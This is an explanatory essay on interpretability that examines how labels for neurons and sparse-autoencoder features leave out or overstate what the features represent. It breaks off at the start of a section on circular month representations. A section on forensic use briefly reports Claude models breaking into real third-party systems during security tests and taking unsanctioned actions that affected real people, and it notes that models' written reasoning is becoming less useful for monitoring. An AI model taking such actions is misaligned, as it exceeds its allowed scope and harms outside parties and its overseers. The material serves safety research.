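# Whether a Model's Internal Representations Are More Complex Than the Words Used to Describe Them

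## What a label says about a model's internals

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, arrive at their outputs. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers search these numbers for patterns. When they find one, they usually report it with a short label, such as "this part of the network responds to plural nouns" or "this part represents truth". The label is often the only part of the finding that reaches anyone besides the people who made it.

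A label of two or three words summarizes thousands of numbers computed over millions of texts, so it leaves something out. The missing part may be detail that a longer description would restore, structure that the model relies on but nobody has noticed, or a by-product of the method used to find the pattern. Some labels instead describe more than the network contains.

### Activations, neurons and directions

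An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Researchers also use the word for a single number in that list. The list defines a point in a space with one axis per number. A neuron is one hidden unit in a model's feed-forward (MLP) layers, and it outputs a single number. The neuron "fires" when that number is clearly above zero.

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time often fails because neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to a mixture of seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older image-recognition network, Inception v1, has a neuron that fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. An accurate label for such a neuron has to list the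 different things it responds to.

A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept. Each combination is a direction in activation space, and the position along that direction corresponds to how strongly the concept is present. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Concepts represented by these directions interfere with each other very little as long as only a few are present at once.

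A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues work through a toy case with a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts the token after A correctly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the mixed neuron. The mixing in this case is a property of the model, so better tools for examining the model would not remove it. Researchers still dispute how common either kind of mixing is in large language models.

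### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model represents concepts as directions in its activations rather than as single neurons, researchers have to find those directions. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each learned direction, together with its strength on each token, is called a feature.

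The encoder takes an activation **x** and computes a strength for every feature *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ is a list of learned weights, *b*ᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction **d**ᵢ by its strength and adds everything up, together with a fixed offset **b**:

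$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. With directions of length 1, that is

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

averaged over many activations. The penalty makes the code sparse: most features are at zero on most tokens.

In a small example, the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder weights equal the directions, the encoder offsets are −4, −5 and −0.5, and the decoder offset is zero. Before ReLU, the feature strengths are 3 − 4 = −1, 4 − 5 = −1 and 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5 = 4.5. ReLU sets the negative strengths to zero, so only the third feature fires. The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6), which is close to (3, 4) but not equal to it.

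The same activation can also be described perfectly, as 3 of the first feature plus 4 of the second. With λ = 1, that description has an error term of 0 and a strength term of 7, for a loss of 7. The imperfect description has an error term of 0.25 and a strength term of 4.5, for a loss of 4.75, so training pushes the SAE toward it. This happens whether or not the model uses the third direction, because the SAE's training doesn't take into account what later layers do with an activation.

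### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, which is the running total to which each layer adds its output. The dictionaries held about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The largest included the best-known feature found with this method, number 31,164,353, called the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature.

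Some of the information in a model's activations is lost before anyone examines a feature. On an average token, fewer than 300 features fired, and together they explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. This share is called the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where 0 is no better than guessing the mean and 1 is perfect. Looking at a single feature also leaves out the others that fired on the same token.

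The feature's dashboard is a page of texts on which it fires. The examples in the paper come from the 20 texts with the strongest firing, and they mention the bridge by name. In one, someone mentions the park next to it, and in another, someone wants to reach it before sunset. The texts are from two public collections and include none of the chat transcripts on which Anthropic had fine-tuned Sonnet. The team also sampled weaker examples from evenly spaced bands of firing strength between zero and the maximum. These samples don't show how many firings fall into each band, so a reader of the page can't tell whether a weak example is rare or typical.

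Then a person, or increasingly another language model, writes the label, in this case "Golden Gate Bridge". To check it, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade about 1,000 firings from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it fits cleanly). Strong firings scored very well, but weak ones scored lower and included some on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

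How much that matters depends on whether all firings count equally or stronger ones count more. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the median firing falls in the range where Anthropic's own scale rates the text as irrelevant to the bridge. Its author compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". A commenter replied that firings should count in proportion to their strength, since deleting weak ones does less damage to the model's predictions. Templeton and colleagues likewise argue that the largest activations have the most effect on behaviour. Both sides seem right, since the label fits the firings with the most effect but doesn't fit most firings.

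*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports two further checks that favour the label. When the researchers gave Sonnet the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. When they fixed the feature at ten times its observed maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The second result is good evidence that the direction has something to do with the bridge, but it concerns an activation stronger than any text in the training data had produced. The researchers report that interesting results usually required such values. They suspect this is because a feature normally fires along with several related ones, and they changed only one.

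The last description was written for the public. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, an announcement from the same week, said that "a specific combination of neurons" activates when Claude encounters a mention or a picture of the bridge. This omits the weak activations and the fact that activation varies in strength. It also omits the SAE, so a direction learned by a second network sounds like a component found inside the first. Even "neurons" is imprecise, because the team decomposed the residual stream, not a layer of neurons. In another summary for general readers, Anthropic described a feature "sensitive to mentions of" the bridge, which is hardly longer and doesn't rule out the omitted details.

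### Three senses of "more complex"

Whether a model's internal representation is more complex than its label depends on what "complex" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

One is the number of bits of information needed to predict when a unit fires and how strongly. "Unit" here means whatever is labelled, which can be a neuron, a feature, a direction or a group of these. If a unit is off, weak, medium or strong equally often, predicting its state perfectly takes 2 bits per token. A label that lets a reader predict only whether the unit is on or off supplies about 0.8 bits. The other 1.2 bits are the remainder, the part of the unit's behaviour that the label does not predict. For the bridge feature, much of the remainder is in the weak firings.

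Complexity can also mean the number of dimensions a concept occupies. A single direction can represent more or less of something, which suits "sadness" or "size". A compass bearing needs two dimensions because bearings form a circle, with 359 degrees as close to north as 1 degree is. Some concepts in language models may also lie along a curve or surface, called a manifold. Templeton and colleagues thought this "quite plausible" in 2024.

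The remaining meaning of "complex" concerns how many roles a unit plays in the model's computation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a "code error" feature that fires on a misspelt variable in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on a typo in English prose. When the researchers artificially raised the feature's activation on correct code, the model printed an error message for a nonexistent error. When they lowered it on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug, and with an extra prompt symbol at the end, it rewrote the code correctly. "Errors in code" is a fair summary of when the feature fires, but a reader couldn't work out these effects from that label.

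A representation can be complex in one of these senses and simple in another, so measuring one kind of complexity cannot settle a claim about another. The neuron that fires on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean takes many words to describe, but its output is one number. A compass bearing can be named in two words but needs two dimensions to represent. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature could in principle fire on one thing with perfect reliability and still have no function.

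### Five explanations for the gap

When a unit behaves in ways its label does not predict, the simplest explanation is that the label is too short. "The Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments" is still ordinary English, and it predicts more of the unit's activations than "the Golden Gate Bridge" does. If a fuller description accounts for the unexpected behavior, the mismatch came from the short label rather than from anything mysterious in the model.

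A longer label won't help if the unit it describes is a fragment of something larger. The 1-million-feature dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million one had two, and the 34-million one had eleven, but Sonnet's own representation of the city is unlikely to have changed. A concept can also be present without having its own feature. Templeton and colleagues observe that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to pick out New York City. In such cases, it is better to describe the group of features.

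A third possibility is that people have no word for the concept. This is hard to show, because a researcher who fails to find a word may not have looked for the right one. Researchers who studied a network trained on the board game Othello at first looked for directions representing "black piece here" and "white piece here" but did not find them. The network instead represented whether the piece on each square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. This concept was unfamiliar to the researchers, but it can be described in plain English.

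The tool can also affect how an activation is described. The two-number example above shows how a sparsity penalty can favour one description of an activation over another that is just as available, and this happens millions of times in a real SAE. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compares the published lists of safety-related features and finds that only 7 of 22 from the smallest dictionary recur in some form in the largest. A commenter objected that the lists were probably not exhaustive, so the count is weak evidence that the features themselves are unstable, but it does show why it is useful to find a feature more than once. A tool artifact is apparent structure, or apparent simplicity, that comes from the method. The test for one is a null model, which is a comparison case where the structure should be absent, such as a network with random weights.

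The last explanation, by contrast, is that the label may overstate what the unit does. Sonnet has features that fire on deception and on power-seeking, and Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. When they asked the model "How do you feel?" and similar questions, one of the active features had a label about an artificial intelligence becoming self-aware and threatening humanity. That feature might be active simply because the model is about to say that it is harmless, and the researchers say they don't know how the model uses it.

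More than one of these can be true of the same unit. The researchers suggest several possible reasons the bridge feature sometimes fires weakly: its strength may express confidence, related ideas may activate it a little, the SAE may separate features imperfectly, directions that aren't quite at right angles may interfere with each other, and the label may be slightly wrong. They also found that rounding small activations down to zero can make features more specific with little loss in reconstruction accuracy. This suggests that at least part of the remainder is noise, but we can't tell from it which part.

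### Why investigators need to know

The answer matters little for the bridge, but it matters more when a label is used as evidence about why a model did something harmful, which is now a regular use of interpretability. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing a network and towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of that work consists of forensic investigations, which he writes "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted".

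Two recent alignment assessments show the stakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

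An investigator might find that a feature labeled "simulated environment" was active at the moment of a break-in. If the label is accurate, the model may have represented its target as fake, which makes the episode look more like a mistake. If the feature fires on any text that mentions a simulation, its activation shows only that the instructions mentioned one. If the feature is one fragment of several, another fragment may have represented the doubt that the target was real. These possibilities support quite different verdicts, but people reading the verdict would see only the label and could not tell which possibility was correct.

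Researchers used to be able to check such a reading against the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming less useful as a second source. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

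## How labels are written and scored, and what they leave out

Language models now write most feature labels, because no team of people could read a dictionary with millions of features. Usually, software first runs a large body of text through the model under study and records where each feature fires. A second model, the explainer, then reads some of the passages where a feature fired and writes a phrase to describe them. A third model, the scorer, uses only that phrase to predict where the feature fires in other passages. Each step loses information, and the score can reveal a loss only if the scoring passages happen to test for it.

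### From GPT-2's neurons to millions of features

The method comes from OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. GPT-4 saw excerpts along with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a phrase. It then had to estimate, from the phrase alone, the activation on every token of ten excerpts, five with very strong firing and five chosen at random. This is simulation scoring. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated ones *s* over all tokens *t*:

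$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation.

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. To explain the low scores, its researchers suggested that many neurons may respond to several unrelated concepts and that some may represent a concept people have no word for. But GPT-4 also wrote worse labels than people did, and scores rose when it revised its drafts against possible counterexamples. So we can't tell from a low score in this work whether the neuron was complicated or the label was bad.

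A high score does not show that the model uses the direction being described. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the OpenAI team's work, reports that neurons in layer 10 had an average score of only 0.147. The team then started from a random direction in the same layer, had GPT-4 describe it, shifted the direction to raise the score, and repeated the process. The average rose to 0.718, which shows that the layer contains directions that are easy to describe.

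Researchers soon moved from labeling neurons to labeling SAE features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built the open-source pipeline that much later work adopted. They recorded features' activations over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B forty 32-token passages, with the tokens that activated the feature marked and the activation strengths listed, and the model wrote a label. At the prices they used, a million labels cost about $200.

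Some omissions result from how the labels are written. The explainer is instructed to keep its description short, avoid listing several possible interpretations, and skip uninformative examples. A feature that responds to three unrelated things therefore tends to get a label for one of them, or a vague phrase covering all three. The passages are also only 32 tokens long, too short to show a pattern that depends on something a page earlier, a limit that Paulo and colleagues acknowledge.

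### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive, so Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests made up of yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer sees a label and several passages, and picks those where it expects the feature to fire. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones the label describes. Given the label "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", the scorer in detection should pick a passage that mentions the Patriots' tight end. In fuzzing, it should accept the marks if they are on "tight end" and reject them if they are on "about". Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B cost an estimated $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, compared with at least $3,600 by simulation.

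When people rated how well 81 labels fitted their passages, fuzzing scores agreed best with the ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). A single label can score very differently on different tests. A label about web addresses that contain query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because marked web addresses are easy to tell from marked ordinary words, while simulation requires the scorer to know which part of the address activates the feature. Another label, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of word, "is", but didn't narrow down the contexts in which "is" activates the feature.

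### A worked example in bits

Neither kind of score translates directly into the share of a unit's behaviour that a label predicts, but we can calculate that share for a simple case. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of tokens. Its label has 80% precision, meaning that the feature fires on 80% of the tokens that fit the label, and 60% recall, meaning that 60% of the tokens on which the feature fires fit the label. In 100,000 tokens:

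| | Feature fires | Feature is off |
|---|---|---|
| Token fits the label | 600 | 150 |
| Token does not fit | 400 | 98,850 |

Without the label, the uncertainty about whether the feature fires on a given token is

$$-0.01\log_2 0.01 - 0.99\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.081 \text{ bits.}$$

With the label, a reader knows whether a token belongs to the top row or the bottom row. In the top row the chance of firing is 80%, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty. In the bottom row it is about 0.4%, which leaves 0.038 bits. Weighting each row by its share of tokens gives

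$$0.0075 \times 0.722 + 0.9925 \times 0.038 \approx 0.043 \text{ bits.}$$

The label accounts for about 0.038 of the 0.081 bits, or 47% of the information about whether the feature fires. It gives no information about how strongly the feature fires. If the firings were split evenly among four bands of strength, identifying the band would take another 2 bits per firing, or 0.02 bits per token, and the label would then account for about 38% of the total.

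The same label would look better in a standard test. Detection and fuzzing usually report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on firing and non-firing examples, where 0.5 is chance. A scorer that applied this label perfectly to each token would be right on 60% of the firing tokens and 99.8% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.80. If the label were much too broad, with a precision of 40%, the share of on/off information would fall from 47% to about 36%, but balanced accuracy would fall only from 0.799 to 0.795. Nearly all the non-firing tokens are unrelated to the label, so a random sample of them contains few of its mistakes.

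### Searching for a label's mistakes

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, looked for those mistakes in the labels of 300 neurons from OpenAI's release, all of which had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the label. Precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50. For a unit that fires on 1% of tokens, a label with those scores would capture about 35% of the information about whether the unit fires. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

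Among these 300 labels, the original score did not predict accuracy, as its correlation with the new measure was −0.1. Huang and colleagues explain why with the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but five random excerpts will almost never contain "2001", so simulation scoring will usually give the label a perfect score.

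The test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero as firing. OpenAI had claimed only that its best labels accounted for most of a neuron's strongest behaviour. If weak firings matter little, the recall figure is less damaging, but errors like the "Thursday" one remain.

More recent work uses harder non-firing examples. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They report that existing labels tend to be too broad and that ordinary scoring fails to show this. A follow-up, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026), examined features that researchers might label "reasoning" because they fire more on reasoning than on other text. Depending on the model and data, between 45% and 90% of these features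 fired when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into non-reasoning text. For those features, "reasoning" is too broad a label, and a list of trigger words would be more accurate.

Another way to test a label is to write new text from it and check whether the feature fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples in which it doesn't. One feature had the label "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Another had a label about web development instructions but responded to code in the programming language Dart. These are showcase examples for a new labelling method, so we can't infer from them how common such errors are. In both, the correct description is as short as the wrong one, and the feature is narrower than its label suggested.

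Getting a high score may not always require reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels. Because of how the test software places its marks, non-firing examples had more marked tokens than firing ones, 3.6 against 1.9 on average. A rule that only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838. The rule needed the number of marks on the non-firing examples as an input, but a version without that input still reached 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models.

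Chen found no sign, however, that the language models were counting marks, and the one scorer tested without the clue scored about the same. On ordinary text without such clues, another scorer's simulated activations had a correlation of 0.331 with the real ones when it was given the right label and 0.013 when it was given a label from a different feature. So the labels do carry information, but a fuzzing score of 0.84 is poor evidence of how much. Chen proposes reporting every score next to the best score that a rule can get without the label. A second comparison also gives reason for caution about high scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

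### Strong examples and weak ones

If the explainer is given only a unit's strongest examples, it has no way to describe the weak ones. Paulo and colleagues wrote one set of labels from top examples only and others from examples across the whole range of firing strength, then tested each on ten equal bands of that range. Labels from top examples were better at ruling out non-firing text, but they missed more of the firing text, especially in the weakest bands. The accuracy of the other labels also fell on weak firings, but by less.

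For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the top examples were nearly all about buffers, and the explainer wrote a long label on "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects. This label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. The explainer wrote another label from a sample across the whole range. This one also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. That sample also includes "rebuffs", "buffets" and the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon. A third label, "words containing 'buff'", is shorter than both and seems to fit better. If it is right, the first label described an abstract concept when the feature was mostly responding to spelling.

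Wider sampling can also make a label worse. Another feature fires on descriptions of food, often leftovers. The explainer labeled it correctly from top examples, and that label scored 0.89 on both tests. From the wider sample, it produced a muddled phrase about prepositions, articles and possession, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, close to chance. The weak firings may be noise, or they may follow a pattern the explainer missed, and the scores don't show which. *DECODE* (2026), a tool for diagnosing failed labels, separates these cases by having people look for a coherent pattern in the examples before they judge the label.

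Standard tests also reveal little about whether a label captures how strongly a feature activates. Simulation requires predicting a strength for every token, but a typical feature is off on almost all of them, so most of the score depends on identifying the tokens where it fires. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more direct test. Its pipeline sorts documents into bands by how strongly they activate a feature, shows the explainer samples from every band, and has a scorer use the label to predict the band of new documents. A label that only separates "on" from "off" can't get a perfect score.

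### What a unit does to the output

All the labels so far describe the text that makes a unit fire, but not what effect the firing has on the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. Later layers might use its output to predict that the next word needs a capital letter, or to help keep count of sentences. "Full stops" would be an accurate label in both cases, but it wouldn't show what the neuron is for.

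For some units, the effect is easier to describe than the trigger. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation but doesn't fire on any simple category of text. They devised a score for such cases, which measures how much easier it is to guess a label after reading text the model wrote with the feature artificially activated. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure than features with high ones. A feature whose triggers look complicated may therefore have effects that are simple to describe.

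Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use the weights alone to separate what switches a feature on from what it does. The encoder weights determine the former, and the decoder direction determines what the feature adds to the residual stream. Comparing the decoder direction with the model's output vocabulary shows which next tokens the feature makes more likely. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features favoured a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". The exact share depends on a cut-off that Liu and Deng chose, and the remaining features may still have an effect, since a feature can also influence where later layers direct their attention. Switching off features that had passed the cut-off changed the score of the predicted token more than switching off comparable features did in 88% to 100% of pairs.

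Labels based on triggers seem to be a poor guide to these effects. Huang and colleagues tested this by copying activations from one prompt into another. If a group of neurons represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", then giving those neurons the values they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran such tests on numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, with labels about numbers as the exception. Neurons whose activation closely tracked the relevant words had far more effect, so the layers did contain neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels mostly didn't identify them.

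### Several labels for one unit

If one phrase isn't enough, researchers can have an AI agent run experiments on a neuron before describing it, or translate activations into whole paragraphs. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that instead gives each unit five short descriptions. PRISM collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the unit's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster.

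To score a description, the researchers had a language model write ten texts that fit it, then measured how often the unit responded more strongly to one of these than to a random text. Chance would give a score of 0.5.

| Units | Best single-label method | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
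| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

PRISM's strong neuron scores in the right-hand column count only the best of its five attempts, while the other methods get a single attempt. Its average description was not clearly better than a single label, and on SAE features the method didn't help at all. This is roughly what one would expect if neurons mix several concepts more often than SAE features do, but Kopf and colleagues instead take the low scores as a reason to doubt that SAE features are easier to interpret.

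The method also sets the number of descriptions at five, so even a unit that responds to exactly one thing gets five, which should then resemble each other. The researchers therefore measure how similar the five are and treat low similarity as the sign of a mixed unit. On that basis they argue that a GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had called possibly monosemantic responds to several distinct concepts. For such a neuron, the missing information can be expressed in ordinary words. PRISM doesn't recover the weak firings, because it samples only the top 1%.

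### One label for many units

Many units can also share one label, a problem that McCann (2026) calls descriptive collision in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. McCann reanalysed labels that human experts had written for 722 features of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, and found only 235 distinct labels. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features across several layers and four kinds of model component. Of the 722 features, 593 (82%) shared a label with at least one other feature, and 291 (40%) shared one with at least nine others.

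To express this in bits, suppose that someone picks one of the *N* features at random and reveals only its label. If *n*ₐ features carry the label *a*, the information that the label *A* gives about the identity of the feature *F* is

$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

With four features, two of which share a label, this gives 2 − (2/4) × 1 = 1.5 bits out of a possible 2. Fully identifying one of the 722 features would take 9.50 bits, and the labels provide 6.65, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits leave a reader who knows the label about as uncertain as if there were seven equally likely features.

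The 30% figure measures ambiguity about which feature a label refers to. It doesn't measure how complicated each feature is, so it doesn't show that the labels miss 30% of what the features represent. The figure would be the same if all 101 "plural nouns" features were exact copies of a simple plural detector. If the annotators had numbered the labels from "plural nouns 1" to "plural nouns 101", that group's share of the ambiguity would disappear, but nobody would know any more about what the features do.

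The choice of features also inflates the result. The labels come from a project that traced how models handle tasks such as making verbs agree with their subjects, so many of the features are for singular and plural. Thirteen of the fifteen most common labels concern grammatical number. They cover 307 features and account for about 2.1 of the 2.85 missing bits, with "plural nouns" alone accounting for 0.9. A random sample from a large dictionary would cover many more topics and probably show fewer collisions among the same number of features. Some labels may also repeat because the model passes the same information from layer to layer, since 60 of the 106 labels that occur more than once appear in at least two layers. McCann accepts that some of this repetition may be harmless.

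The annotators' notes are better evidence that the labels leave something out. Seventy features have a note, and 39 of these notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Some features labeled "plural nouns" fire in algebra, others in scientific text or in several languages, and some make "are" or "were" more likely as the next word. In these cases the annotators knew more than they put in the label, and could say it in a few more words. The gap is a communication artifact, which a fuller description of the same unit would fix. Most features have no note, and we can't tell whether the annotators had nothing to add or just didn't write it down.

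McCann also proposes a test that would help. Detection asks whether a label separates text that activates a feature from text that doesn't. The discrimination score asks whether it separates the feature *f* from its nearest neighbours, the set *D*(*f*) of *k* other features that tend to fire on the same text:

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in D(f)} \Pr\left[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\right]$$

Here *t*⁺ is a text on which *f* fires and the neighbour *g* doesn't, *t*⁻ is a text on which *g* fires and *f* doesn't, and *J* is a judge's estimate, based on *f*'s label, of the probability that *f* fires. If "plural nouns" describes both features equally well, the score is about 0.5, even if the label scores well on detection. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test takes about 32 times as much computation as a detection score. McCann has not yet run it. A correction that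 takes less computation is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, but changing "plural nouns" to "nouns in the plural" would restore the score.

Running the discrimination test with a short label and again with a longer one could separate two of the possible explanations for a gap. Suppose the short label scores 0.5 and the longer one, "plural nouns in algebra", scores 0.9. Then the features differ, and the short label left out a difference that English can express. If no description anyone tries scores above 0.5, the features may be duplicates, at least on the texts tested, they may differ only by noise, or they may differ in a way that nobody has yet put into words.

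### Replacing prose with a structured language

A label in ordinary English can be accurate but still vague. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's neuron labels, and asked whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. The label "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" is also vague, because it is unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggested that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might work better.

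*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines such a notation, modelled on the patterns programmers use to search text. It has three basic elements. `[:symbol color:]` matches only the string "color", `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring", and `[:field color:]` matches words such as "red" and "blue". A writer can chain elements, offer alternatives, make an element optional, or restrict a pattern to a context such as politics. The label for a feature that fires on times followed by "p.m." is `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

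The researchers had GPT-4o-mini label features of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B in this notation and in prose. The structured and prose labels were about equally accurate, but the median structured label had 41 characters, against 139 for the prose method of Paulo and colleagues and 55 for an older one based on OpenAI's. So much of the text in the longest labels had no bearing on when the feature fired. In another study, 24 AI experts read labels and, for each one, wrote some phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. They did as well or better with the structured label on 9 of 12 features. For a feature that fires on "expected to", one prose label added a remark about anticipating future events. This misled a participant into offering "the phrase expected to" as a near miss, when it in fact activated the feature strongly.

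Structured labels could also be too short. One feature fires on days of the week inside full sentences, but its label, `[:field days of the week:]`, led many participants to write just "Monday", which activated it only slightly. Another feature fires on famous musicians' names, but its label, `[:field musician:]`, wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate it too.

Structured labels were also more consistent. When the explainer was given different samples of the same feature's examples, it produced an identical structured label 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the older prose method and never for the newer one. This complicates McCann's expectation that collisions will be at least as common among machine-written labels. If a prose method almost never produces the same label twice for one feature, exact matches between different features should be rare, and counting them would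 miss most of the real overlap. Boggust and colleagues consider identical labels for similar features useful because they make duplicates easy to find. In Gemma, two features in different layers that both fire on the word "Advertisement" have the same structured label but different prose labels.

The notation also provides a rough measure of complexity, the number of elements in a label. Labels for features in later layers had more elements on average, and more abstract ones, than labels for features in early layers. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels, and a label may be longer or shorter than the feature requires. For some features that mix many concepts, GPT-4o-mini produced long lists of unrelated symbols. This can happen because the feature is complicated or because GPT-4o-mini found no pattern and copied out its examples.

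## Concepts that lie along curves rather than single directions

Most of the labels discussed so far describe single neurons or single SAE features, each of which outputs one number. The months run in a circle, so they don't fit on a single scale. If a model arranges them in a circle, even a well-written label for one direction describes only part of the arrangement.

### The months as points on a circle

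Number the months from *m* = 1 for January to *m* = 12 for December, and give each one the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

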